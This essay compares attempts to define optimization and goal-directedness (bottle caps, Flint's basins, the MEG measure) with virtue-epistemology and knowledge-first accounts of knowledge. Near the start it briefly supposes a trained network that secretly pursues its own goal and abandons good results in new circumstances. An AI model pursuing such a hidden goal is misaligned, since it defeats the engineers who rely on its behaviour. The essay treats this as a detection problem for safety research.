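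Some of the disagreement arises because some people want to measure how hard a result is to achieve, while the measures give higher scores to better results. One reader pointed out that robbing someone and getting away with it may be harder than getting a menial job, even if the job pays more. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), another reader imagined two buttons, one that creates the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but Yudkowsky's measure gives them vastly different scores.

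### What would happen without the optimizer

Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, worried that engineers might train a neural network to control something, rewarding it for good results, without knowing that the network was itself optimizing for another goal. Pursuing that goal might have produced good results so far, but in new circumstances the network might pursue it at the expense of those results. Filan wanted a definition of optimization that would let the engineers detect this from the network's code before they ran it.

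Filan considered a comparative definition, under which a system S optimizes for a goal G to the extent that G is higher than it would be if S did not exist or did something random. A bottle cap meets this definition, since water stays in a bottle much more reliably with a cap than without one. But the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in, so the definition is too weak. Filan credits the example to his fellow researcher Abram Demski.

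Yudkowsky can exclude the cap because "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than any goal does. So Filan added his own liver as a counterexample, since it is hard to describe. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and few changes to its behavior would make him much richer. The comparative definition therefore implies that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

Readers suggested repairs, several of which met objections. One proposed saying only that the cap and the liver are "downstream" of an optimizer. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns, which led to the added condition that the optimizer must have helped cause the thing. Another reader noted that the liver affects income only through health, so it is better described as optimizing health. But by the same reasoning we could trace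 its effects back to particular chemical reactions, so we would need a rule for when to stop. A third suggested that an optimizer must sense something, have at least two options, and choose between them in a way that tends to raise some quantity. This excludes the cap but might include bubbles rising through boiling water, which the reader was willing to accept. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that did what he had asked for.

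He also found a case where the comparative definition is too strong. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go well and trying to win. Unknown to him, the champion Shin Jinseo stands behind him and will take over if he starts to play badly or disappears. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so he does not meet the definition, although he is plainly optimizing for a win. He adapted this from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's cases about moral responsibility, in which someone freely decides to do what a hidden device would have forced them to do anyway.

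The case is a form of preemption, with Shin in Billy's position. One could repair the definition as Halpern repaired the but-for test, by holding fixed that Shin never touches the board. Then, without Filan, Filan's side would lose. But the definition would face the same disputes about which facts to hold fixed.

A commenter in the same thread questions what Filan's goal is. If he only wanted his side to win, he would do best to let Shin play. Perhaps he is instead optimizing for "winning by myself" or "having fun", and removing him would prevent both. Any behavior could be explained this way if every goal were allowed, so the commenter would allow only simple goals, an approach they credit to the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy.

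This works for a player who knows about Shin, but Filan doesn't know about Shin. The reply gives its own example of this difficulty. Alice has spent her life in a room with one button. Everyone has given her excellent evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. She likes paintings, so she presses it often. If we infer her goal from the button's real effects, we will conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. To avoid this, we must know what Alice believes, or judge her by some standard set of beliefs that she may not share. The reply therefore replaces the problem of defining optimization with that of finding out what a system believes, which for an AI system may be just as hard.

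### Systems that return to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so despite disturbances. Flint abandons the attempt to separate the optimizer from the thing it optimizes, and counts everything involved as part of the system. When a team builds a house, the system includes the builders, the bricks and the site. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it in the morning.

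His first example is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess x of 1 and adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it calculates the slope of this expression, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the guess. The first slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses climb toward 1.41421. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses fall back toward the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

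The program's basin is smaller than the one Flint gives, which includes every number the computer can store. If someone changes the guess to −3, the program settles on minus the square root of two. At 0, the slope is zero and the program stops there. At 30, each correction overshoots by more than the last. These cases don't refute the definition, because Flint expects every basin to have an edge, but finding the edge takes some work even for a program of a few lines.

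A ball in a valley also qualifies. Its basin is everywhere in the valley that someone could put it, and its target is the bottom. The ball still reaches the bottom after a push, but not after being carved into a cube. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also overcome a barrier across the slope. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree.

| System | Disturbance | Result | Optimizing system? |
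|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Someone pushes the ball uphill | It rolls back down | Yes, weakly |
| Ball in a valley with a robot | A barrier blocks the ball | The robot moves it over the barrier | Yes |
| Tree | Someone cuts off a branch | It keeps growing toward full size | Yes |
| Moving billiard balls | Someone moves one ball | They come to rest in different places | No |
| Satellite | Something pushes it | It stays in its new orbit | No |
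| Capped bottle of water | Some water ends up outside | It stays outside | No |

Flint describes optimizing systems by three features. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. *Duality* is how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. We can do this for a robot moving a vase, but not for a tree. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few bits of memory can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change will make the ball roll to a new place. Changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells.

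The bottle cap does not meet the definition because its target is no smaller than its basin: the water is in the bottle in both. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is an optimizer, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A person with a liver who is trying to make money is part of an optimizing system, and no single part of that system has to do the optimizing.

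Filan thinks this definition handles his Go case correctly, at least against a weaker opponent. It does so by describing the whole room, which tends toward a win for Filan's side. But the room would have the same tendency if Filan were asleep and Shin made all the moves. The definition avoids the counterexample but doesn't identify which of them is trying to win. An engineer would need that kind of answer to tell whether one network inside a larger system is optimizing.

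A critical review published with Flint's essay also objects that mathematicians already study such systems under the name of attractors, and that the clause about disturbances is redundant, since a system that converges from everywhere in its basin will also recover from any disturbance that leaves it in the basin. The review also argues that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds toward its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we ignore this ability, the risks from optimization will include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different solutions from those for AI risk.

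Flint doesn't claim that every optimizing system is an agent, so this is an objection to the usefulness of his definition more than to its accuracy. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, similarly accepts in *Defining optimization* that simple attractors count as optimizers, and expects the more interesting cases to be agents. It also says that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, although people tend to feel they "know it when they see it".

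### Measures of goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure how far a system acts as if it had a goal. Many start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues tested whether a moving object was better explained as an "agent" with a goal or as a "device" that follows a rule. Their method gave each explanation a probability, which started higher for simpler explanations. It classed an object that ran in circles as a device and one that went straight to a particular place as an agent.

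In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues defined agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that this approach only sorts systems into agents and non-agents, and that someone has to label by hand which variables describe mechanisms. They propose a graded measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG. For a single decision, it is

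MEG(π, U) = max over m in M of Eπ[log m(D | I) − log(1/n)]

π is the system's actual behavior, U is the utility function it might be optimizing, D is its choice among n options, and I is the information it has. M is a set of predictions of the system's behavior. For each average utility the system could achieve, M contains the most random behavior that would achieve it, so that a clumsy agent can still count as having a goal. Eπ is the average over what the system actually does. The formula measures how much better we can predict the system by assuming that it pursues U, with whatever competence fits best, than by guessing at random.

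Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction in M gives the same 80 percent probability. Using natural logarithms, the average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

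MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score does not depend on the units of utility, and that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. A bottle cap has only one option, so it scores zero. But Filan's liver can score above zero for his income if we treat the many things a liver could do as its options, because what it actually does is easy to predict by assuming that it maximizes his income. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system affects a target only through something else, it scores at least as high for the intermediate thing as for the target, so the liver would score at least as high for Filan's health as for his income. This makes the earlier suggestion about health exact, but the liver still has a score for income.

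MEG also has trouble with the Go player. Suppose Filan's side wins 70 percent of the time if he plays well, and 95 percent of the time if he plays badly and Shin takes over. Filan always plays well, which gives his side the lower chance. MEG gives the highest score both to systems that always do the best thing for a goal and to those that always do the worst, so Filan gets the highest score for winning, but for the wrong reason, since he always does what makes winning less likely. The researchers mention a version with negative scores for systems that do worse than chance, but on that version Filan appears to be optimizing to lose. We could correct this by using what he believes about his moves instead of their real effects, but then we have the problem of Alice and her button again.

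In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their cases are weak objections to MEG. If there is no cheese in the maze, or if the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, so MEG's score of zero seems reasonable. In another case, two mice each have to guess what the other will do. The calculations quickly become too large to carry out, but this is a problem with computing the measure rather than with its meaning.

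Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about how finely to describe goals is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behavior in the maze fits all three. They infer that a measure like MEG only measures how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since Dennett's view is about what helps us predict. A measure can also be relative and still objective, as speed is once we specify what it is relative to. But two people who choose different variables may get different scores for the same mouse, just as two people with different models of a shattered bottle may disagree about what caused it to shatter.

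Looking inside the system would not settle the matter either. Xu and Rivera have recently trained classifiers to recognize goal-directedness from a network's internal states, which is close to what Filan wanted. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the researchers still have to decide which training examples count as goal-directed.

### The argument from precedent

In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi wrote about two ways to clarify goal-directedness. One is to start from people's intuitions about goals. The other is to start from the arguments that AI is dangerous and work out what property those arguments require. Shimi had given up on the second approach because the arguments he looked at, such as the argument that an AI with a goal will try to improve itself, seemed to rely on the intuitions he was trying to clarify. He planned to find a definition, test it against philosophical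 intuitions, and only then test it against the arguments about AI risk.

A commenter replied that looking for one fundamental property was bad philosophy. We should not expect a formal definition of agency, because there is none of tables, democracy, knowledge or morality, although philosophers have spent centuries on such concepts. The commenter recommended treating agency as a loose cluster of traits, and asking which traits are useful to include and how they interact. Written out in full, the argument from precedent is:

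1. Philosophers have tried for a long time to define knowledge exactly, and every attempt has failed.
2. They failed because knowledge is a complex concept of a kind that has no exact definition.
3. Agency and optimization are concepts of the same kind.
4. Therefore, we should not expect to find exact definitions of agency or optimization.

Shimi answered that he too wanted definitions for a purpose. He thought there was probably a core concept of goal-directedness, close to the human case, which researchers could adapt to different uses. Finding that core first seemed more efficient than starting from one use. He cited Halpern's approach to causation, which Livengood had praised, as a model. Shimi accepted that the finished definition might not match the ordinary word, but he assumed that there was a core to find, which the commenter doubted.

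Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, worried that the order of Shimi's tests could lead researchers to reject a definition for no good reason, because it might work well in the arguments about AI risk but fail a test against philosophical intuitions. He thought intuitions should guide the search for a definition but not serve as a test it must pass. Shimi agreed that a definition could discard some intuitions if it served the arguments. For example, classing bottle caps as very weak optimizers may not be a reason to reject a definition of optimization that reliably picks out dangerous AI systems.

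The weakest premise in the argument from precedent is the second, that knowledge has no definition. The record supports the first, that attempts to define it have repeatedly failed, although the cycle of repairs and counterexamples began with Gettier's paper in 1963, not centuries ago. But there are several possible explanations for these failures. Knowledge may have no definition, philosophers may have relied on unreliable judgments about cases, or they may have been trying to define the wrong thing. Only the first explanation would establish the second premise, and each would have different implications for defining optimization.

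Some philosophers would support the third premise. *Nature, Agency, and the Nature of Agency* discusses Elijah Millgram's view that "agent" is like "game", a word for things that resemble one another but have no feature common to all of them. *Agency is not a natural kind* argues that agency has no clear boundary in nature and is a description we use to summarize many facts about how a system makes decisions. A commenter on that post replied that agency might still be as good a scientific category as many in biology. The premise is also less plausible for optimization than for agency. Flint, who later tested definitions of knowledge in a similar way, was willing to give up the word "optimizer", and MEG is a newly designed quantity. If a definition introduces a new concept, failing to capture an old one counts less against it.

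Biological life is another possible precedent. *We are confused about agency* compares agency with life, which takes many forms and works by many mechanisms but obeys some common principles. If agency is similar, researchers could learn a great deal about it without ever finding a single elegant theory. One critic preferred a comparison with physics before Einstein, when problems with the accepted theory of space and time were clues to a better one. The author replied that there is no reason to expect such a theory for agents with limited computing power. Another commenter accepted the comparison with life but noted that biologists before Darwin also knew many facts about living things and still lacked the ideas they needed to explain them.

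## Success through competence, success through luck, and robust optimization

Flint's definition of optimization does not depend on what makes a system reach its target reliably, and the safety condition on knowledge does not depend on what keeps a belief from being false. Ernest Sosa, who proposed the safety condition, later defined knowledge by how a person gets to the truth. On this definition, people know something when they are right because of their own competence.

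### The archer and the two gusts

Sosa explains the idea with an archer. A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if the archer shoots skillfully, and *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose a gust of wind blows a skillful shot off course, then a second gust blows it back and it hits the bullseye. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because the archer's skill does not explain the hit.

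Sosa treats a belief as an attempt to reach the truth. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if the person forms it competently, and apt if it is true because of that competence. He defines knowledge as apt belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this definition handles Gettier's second case straightforwardly. The misleading evidence about Jones's Ford corresponds to the gust that blows the archer's arrow off course, and Brown's happening to be in Barcelona corresponds to the gust that blows it back. Smith reasons well and reaches a true conclusion, but it is true because of where Brown is, so his belief is not apt.

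The definition also avoids Zagzebski's recipe, since no false belief can be true because of competence. Unlike the condition "justified and true", aptness requires a connection between the person's competence and the belief's truth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* quotes Sosa's definition of a competence as a disposition, based in the person, that would make success at least highly likely in appropriately normal conditions. He applies it to anything with an aim, even an unintentional one such as a heartbeat. Because the pattern is so general, we have some hope of explaining aptness without assuming what knowledge is, and we can sensibly ask whether a machine's success is apt.

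### Virtue and credit

Zagzebski developed a related definition in her 1996 book *Virtues of the Mind*. In the version she gives in *What is Knowledge?*, Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that arises out of acts of intellectual virtue. An act of intellectual virtue meets three conditions:

1. it arises from the motive that belongs to a virtue such as open-mindedness or thoroughness;
2. it is what people with that virtue characteristically do in the circumstances;
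3. it reaches the truth *because of* these features.

She defends the third condition with a Gettier case about action. A conscientious judge follows an impeccable procedure and finds the wrong man guilty. Somebody then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge accidentally sentences the right man. The judge acted from good motives and achieved his aim, but Zagzebski thinks his act doesn't deserve the praise it would have earned if he had identified the killer himself.

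Zagzebski's definition is more demanding than Sosa's in one respect, because good eyesight is enough for a competence but a virtue involves a motive. It may therefore seem to rule out simple perceptual knowledge. Zagzebski replies that the motive can be weak and unconscious, and that a virtuous person looking at a white wall just glances at it and believes what she sees. The philosopher John Greco raised the opposite worry, that the definition is too permissive. A person can perform one act of virtue without having the virtue as a settled habit, and might not do the same next time. Zagzebski accepts that his point deserves more attention, but thinks that requiring settled habits would deny knowledge to children.

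Greco gives "because of" a more specific meaning. According to Carter's *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, Greco holds that people know something when their ability is the most *salient* part of the causal explanation of why they believe the truth. Salience depends on what is normal and on what we want to explain. We usually explain a fire by the dropped cigarette and not by the oxygen in the room, although the fire needed both. Greco thinks a person's ability is salient by default, but in Gettier cases something abnormal is salient instead. He also makes abilities relative to an environment, so someone who can tell the color of a wall in an ordinary room doesn't have that ability in a house of illusions.

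Independently of Gettier cases, these definitions help explain why knowledge seems to be worth more than a true belief that falls short of it. The reliability of a belief's source doesn't easily explain the difference, since a cup of espresso from a reliable machine is no better than an identical cup from an unreliable one. But people do value a hit that shows an archer's skill more than a lucky one, and if knowledge is success through ability, it has the same additional value.

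### A visitor, a barn and a thermometer

Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection is that a person can gain knowledge mainly through somebody else's ability. In her example, Morris has just arrived in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult he sees, a lifelong resident, who tells him that it is two blocks east of the station. Morris believes this and seems to know it. Yet he is right almost entirely because the resident knows the city. Greco's condition therefore seems too strong, and such cases are common, since people learn a great deal by asking others.

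Greco replies that the story leaves out whether Morris is good at judging whom to believe. If he is, and would have ignored someone who was visibly confused, his own ability is salient and he knows. If he would have believed anybody, his ability is not salient, but he doesn't know either. Carter finds this convincing only for the gullible Morris. Greco says salience depends on our interests, and people who exchange information are very interested in finding good informants. The resident's knowledge may therefore be more salient than Morris's even when Morris is a careful listener.

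Carter prefers Sosa's version of aptness, which does not rely on salience. Sosa requires success to come "sufficiently" through competence, so competence need not be the main cause. But it is hard to say how much is sufficient. Smith's reasoning also contributed to his being right about Barcelona, since he would have had no belief about it otherwise. A requirement lenient enough to include Morris must still exclude Smith, and it is unclear that any *amount* of contribution would separate them.

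The barn façades create the opposite difficulty. Henry uses his good eyesight to correctly identify a real barn, so his belief seems apt, though it isn't safe. Some defenders of aptness say Henry loses his ability to recognize barns in a district full of façades, much as Greco says of the house of illusions. Others say he still has the ability, but luck explains his success better than the ability does. Sosa accepts that Henry knows. He points out that an archer's shot can be apt even if a strong gust nearly ruined it, or if somebody nearly drugged her before the competition.

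Sosa distinguishes several grades of knowledge to explain why people hesitate about such cases. Greco's review of Sosa's 2021 book *Epistemic Explanations* describes a grade that Sosa added, "secure" knowledge. In one example, Simone is an ace pilot who often trains in a simulator but always thinks she is in a real cockpit. Today she is flying a real mission. Sosa says that she knows this, but not securely, because she could so easily have been in the simulator. This is a reasonable account of our mixed reactions, but it makes the definition harder to test. If someone judges that a person doesn't know something, a defender can answer that the person lacks only a higher grade of knowledge.

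Duncan Pritchard offers a case of belief that is safe but not apt. As *Stratified Virtue Epistemology* recounts it, Temp checks the temperature of a room on a thermometer that, unknown to him, is broken and fluctuates at random. A hidden helper controls the heating, and whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, the helper makes the room match the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily have been false, so they are safe, but he doesn't seem to know the temperature.

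Pritchard (2013), in *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge*, uses a similar example, in which someone flips a coin to form beliefs about the color of the next person's socks, and a friendly demon changes the socks to match. He calls this the wrong "direction of fit", because the facts change to suit the person's beliefs, whereas a person who knows has beliefs that respond to the facts. Pritchard concludes that ruling out luck isn't enough to define knowledge, since the coin-flipper's beliefs are guaranteed to be true and so aren't lucky, but they still aren't knowledge.

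Pritchard therefore combines two conditions in his *anti-luck virtue epistemology*. A person knows something if and only if their true belief is safe and their cognitive ability is a significant part of why they are right. The safety condition excludes Henry. The ability condition is meant to exclude Temp, but it is weaker than Greco's so that it can include Morris.

| Case | Right mainly because of ability? | Safe? | Usual judgment |
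|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Barcelona | No | No | Not knowledge |
| Henry and the barn | Apparently | No | Not knowledge, though Sosa disagrees |
| Temp and the thermometer | No | Yes | Not knowledge |
| Morris in Chicago | Only partly | Yes, if he is a careful listener | Knowledge |

The combination fits all four judgments only if Temp lacks the required ability. But Temp reads the thermometer correctly, and he would be wrong if he misread it, so his eyesight contributes something to his success, as Morris's listening does. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, argues that Pritchard's definition does not guarantee the right direction of fit, although Pritchard added the ability condition for that purpose. Pritchard could require the ability to respond to the temperature itself, not just to the dial. That would exclude Temp, but Pritchard would then have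 to specify how the ability must be connected with the truth, which Sosa and Greco were already trying to do.

### The meaning of "because of"

All these definitions depend on the relation "because of", which nobody has managed to define. Zagzebski says she knows of no adequate analysis of it. She suggests asking whether the person would still have reached the truth in very similar circumstances, but only as a rough test, not as an explanation of what "because of" means.

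The relation can't simply be causation either, even if philosophers agreed on what causation is. "Because of competence" has to mean that the competence produced the success in the right way. The archer's skill is one of the causes of the bullseye, since the same two gusts would have carried a badly aimed arrow somewhere else. The hit passes the but-for test and also counts as an effect of the skill on Halpern's definition, but the shot still isn't apt.

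Philosophers of action know this problem well. According to a causal definition, a person does something intentionally if their desires and beliefs cause them to do it. In 1973 Donald Davidson, who thought that every intentional action has such causes, described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hands loosen and the other man falls. They cause the movement that satisfies the desire, but he does not let go intentionally.

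Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, and Carter compares Gettier cases to it. One can repair the definition by adding that the desire must cause the action "in the right way", but Davidson doubted that anyone could say what the right way is. One plausible requirement is that the desire must work through the climber's control over his hands. This helps with the climber, and it resembles Sosa's appeal to competence, but a desire can work through a person's abilities and still cause the action in the wrong way. The similarity between Gettier cases and deviant causal chains suggests that the difficulty isn't peculiar to knowledge, and that a good account of "the right way" would help to define both knowledge and intentional action.

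Even the judgment about the two gusts depends on details. In *When Is a Belief True Because of Luck?*, Greene imagines an archer shooting through a tunnel with two fans that blow from opposite sides. Each has a 10 percent chance of switching on. The archer works out that a straight shot will hit if neither fan blows (0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent) or if both do (0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent), and shoots straight. If both blow and the arrow hits, Greene thinks the success is due to skill, because the archer had allowed for this possibility.

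Greene supports this with the example of a poker player who calls a bet because she correctly judges that she has more than a 95 percent chance of winning. An unlucky king appears, but then a lucky ace wins her the hand. Greene argues that her win isn't just luck, since that sequence of cards was one of the ways of winning that made her decision a good one. On this view, a success is due to competence only if the person based the attempt partly on the possibility that came about. In Sosa's original case, the archer presumably aimed without considering the possibility of two gusts.

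Greene makes a good case that an unlikely rescue doesn't always stop a success from being due to skill. The claim that thinking about the rescue can make the difference between luck and skill is less convincing. If an archer in an open field briefly considers that two gusts might cancel each other out, and they do, the hit seems just as lucky as it would have been without that thought. Greene allows for a stricter version on which some possibilities are too improbable to count, but that version needs a limit on how improbable a possibility can be and still count.

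Competence and safety also differ in how much failure they allow. In *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, Shepherd and Carter (2022) discuss the baseball player Albert Pujols, who got a hit in about 36 percent of his official turns at bat in 2003. They argue that he got these hits intentionally, because years of practice had given him exceptional control over his swing. But as he swung he usually didn't know that he was getting a hit, because he could so easily have failed. If they are right, a success can be due to competence and still be far from safe. Similarly, an optimizer with a difficult goal might fail most of the time, and its successes might still be due to competence.

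### A robot and two draughts

Robustness to disturbance resembles safety, because both concern what would happen if circumstances were somewhat different. Producing a result through the system's own workings resembles aptness. The new examples below adapt the archer and Temp cases to a robot.

A robot has to roll a ball along a corridor to a mark. It aims the ball well, but a draught from a door blows the ball off line. A draught from a window then blows it back, and it stops on the mark. The robot is good at its task and the ball reaches the mark, but the robot's skill doesn't explain why the ball ends up there.

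Suppose we say that a robot achieved a result by optimization if it got the result and is the kind of robot that usually does. Zagzebski's recipe refutes this definition. We take a run in which a draught makes a good robot fail, and add a second draught that cancels the effect of the first. The run now meets both conditions, but the robot did not achieve the result by optimization.

The recipe does not work against Flint's definition, which concerns a tendency and has no separate requirement of success that luck could satisfy. A system tends toward the mark if its robot is good and not if its robot is bad, whether or not the ball hits on a particular run. But this advantage is modest. In Sosa's terms, Flint has defined something like competence, whereas the recipe is used against definitions of knowledge, which is a successful exercise of competence. Flint's definition does not tell us whether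 a particular outcome was the system's own doing.

A tendency to succeed can also depend on lucky surroundings. Suppose the corridor has two fans like those in Greene's tunnel, and each blows on 10 percent of runs. One robot can aim the ball from anywhere in the corridor but can't see it after pushing it. Another has a camera, follows the ball and corrects its path. If the fans switch on independently, the robot without a camera succeeds on 82 percent of runs. If a wiring fault makes them always switch on together, that robot succeeds every time, even though it works the same way and each fan still blows on 10 percent of runs.

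| Robot | Fans independent | Fans always together | One fan always on, the other off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a camera | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| With a camera | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the corridor with the wiring fault, the two robots have the same perfect record. If we count the fans as part of the system, both systems tend toward the mark, and Flint could reasonably say that both are optimizing. If we count the fans as disturbances from outside, the robot without a camera withstands every disturbance it meets. Flint can answer that other disturbances matter too, including a single gust, which this robot could not withstand. That is the right answer for anyone who plans to use the robot in another building. But no system can withstand everything, so we have to decide which disturbances to consider, much as a defender of safety has to decide which situations are nearby.

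Temp's case also has a counterpart, in which a robot pushes the ball at random and a hidden helper moves the mark to wherever the ball stops. The ball always ends up on the mark. Flint's definition counts the whole room as an optimizing system, which seems correct, because the helper is working to keep the ball and the mark together. But crediting the robot would be a mistake. An engineer could discover this by gluing the mark to the floor, after which the ball would usually miss it.

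Tests like this one can often show whether a result depends on a system's own workings, even without a definition of "because of". In the corridor with independent fans, covering the camera would lower the second robot's success rate to 82 percent, which would show that the camera had been contributing. The test fails if another robot takes over whenever someone covers the camera, as the champion would in Filan's game of Go. The engineer would then have to discover the backup and switch it off for the test to work.

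## The view that knowledge cannot be analyzed

Sosa, Greco and Zagzebski all used "because of" to explain knowledge, but none of them could define that relation. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks epistemologists had no good reason to expect a definition of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he takes knowledge as a starting point and uses it to explain belief, evidence and assertion. Philosophers call this approach *knowledge-first epistemology*.

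### Red and colored, parents and ancestors

Most epistemologists agree that anyone who knows something believes it and is right. Williamson thinks it does not follow that knowledge is true belief plus some further ingredient. Being colored is necessary but not sufficient for being red, yet there is no independent condition that we can add to "colored" to get "red". The only conditions that work are themselves defined using "red", such as "red if colored". Anything that is colored, and is red if colored, is red, but nobody could learn what red is from that definition. Similarly, any X that satisfies "knowledge = true belief + X" may have to be defined in terms of knowledge.

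This removes one reason to expect an analysis, but it doesn't show that none exists. A physicist might define red by the light a surface reflects, without using "colored" in the definition. Similarly, Sosa's definition of knowledge as apt belief does not simply add a separate condition to true belief.

Williamson's example of parents and ancestors goes further, because it includes a proof that "parent" cannot be defined using only the idea of an ancestor. A good attempt is that your parents are the ancestors of yours who are not ancestors of any of your other ancestors. This correctly excludes your grandmother, who is an ancestor of one of your parents. It fails only in rare cases of incest. If a man has a son with his daughter, he is an ancestor of the boy's mother, so the definition wrongly implies that he is not the boy's parent.

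No refinement can fix this. The man and his daughter's mother are both ancestors of the daughter and of the boy. If the man and the woman swapped places in the family tree, every fact about who is an ancestor of whom would stay the same. A definition that mentions only ancestry must therefore give the same answer about both, yet of the two, only the man is the boy's parent.

A definition can therefore be right in nearly every case without being a step toward a correct one. So the fact that the definitions after Gettier came close gives us less reason to hope that one more repair would succeed. The example also shows that we may be trying to explain two concepts in the wrong order. We can't define "parent" in terms of "ancestor", but we can easily define "ancestor" in terms of "parent", since your ancestors are your parents, their parents, and so on. Williamson suggests that we might likewise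 explain belief in terms of knowledge.

Williamson gives several other reasons not to expect an analysis. Some concepts must lack one, because definitions have to stop somewhere. Bertrand Russell had a reason to look for analyses, because he thought we can understand a proposition only if we are directly acquainted with everything in it, but few philosophers still accept that theory. Finally, Williamson argues that people care a great deal about who knows what, which would be hard to understand if knowledge were the "ad hoc sprawl" that its definitions have become. This last argument is weak, because people also care a great deal about citizenship, which the law defines with long lists of clauses and exceptions.

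### The most general factive mental state

An attitude is *factive* if a person can have it only toward truths. You can believe or fear that it is raining when it isn't, but you can't see or remember that it is raining unless it is. In the book's opening chapter, *A State of Mind*, Williamson proposes that knowing is the most general factive mental state, the one you are in whenever you are in any factive mental state. He compares knowing to being colored. Anyone who knows something knows it in a particular way, such as by seeing or remembering it, just as anything colored has a particular color. But a person can understand "know" without having the concept of seeing, just as they can understand "colored" without having the concept of green.

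He states the proposal as rules for a class of verbs that includes "see" and "remember". A verb in this class describes a state and not a process, attributes an attitude toward a proposition, and has a meaning that is not composed of simpler meanings. The rules are:

1. if someone stands in the relation that such a verb describes to the proposition P, then P is true;
2. "know" is a verb of this class;
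3. if any verb of this class applies to a person and P, then the person knows P.

Rules 2 and 3 determine when "know" applies, given the rest of the class. Suppose another verb, "schnow", obeyed them too. Anyone who schnows P would know P, because "know" is the most general verb in the class. By the same reasoning, anyone who knows P would schnow P, so the two verbs would apply in the same cases. Williamson compares this with identity, which two rules also determine without dividing it into parts: everything is identical with itself, and if x is identical with y, then whatever is true of x is true of y.

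The phrase "believe truly" also applies only to truths. If it belonged to the class, rule 3 would imply that every true belief is knowledge. Williamson excludes it because its meaning is composed of the meanings of "believe" and "true". But by the same standard, "know" belongs to the class only if its meaning has no parts. His account therefore assumes, without separate evidence, that "know" has no such analysis.

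Williamson has given up on analyzing knowledge, but philosophers still test his account with counterexamples, including counterexamples to rule 3. Suppose you see rain but don't believe that it is raining, because you have strong evidence that you are hallucinating. One could say that you see that it is raining but don't know it. Williamson answers that you see the rain but do not see *that* it is raining. Similarly, someone who has never heard of chess can watch Olga playing it without seeing that she is playing chess. *Non-Accidentally Factive Mental States* (2016) rejects earlier counterexamples by Sosa and Baron Reed and offers a new one, a basic factive state that does not amount to knowledge. *Has Williamson's Claim that Knowledge Is the Most General Factive Mental State Been Disproved?* (2021) examines objections of this kind and others that try to separate knowing from believing.

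### How knowledge explains evidence, belief and assertion

Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything that person knows, and nothing else. Suppose you know that a man crept out of a room with a bloody knife and that a body was later found there. That knowledge can justify your belief that he is a murderer even if he is innocent. In Gettier's second case, Smith's evidence includes the fact that Jones has long owned a Ford, but not the claim that Jones owns one now, because that claim is false and so Smith doesn't know it.

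On this account, to believe something is roughly to treat it as if you knew it, especially by relying on it when you decide what to do. Albert, the quiz contestant who thinks he is guessing, is reluctant to rely on his answer, so by this standard he doesn't clearly believe it, and for the same reason he doesn't clearly know it either. Knowledge can therefore require belief even if belief is not a component of knowledge.

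Knowledge may also explain actions better than true belief does. Someone who knows something is less likely to stop believing it when new evidence turns up. If Smith set out to visit Brown in Barcelona because of his belief about the Ford and Barcelona, he would probably turn back once he noticed Jones was driving a rental car. Someone who knew where Brown was would keep going.

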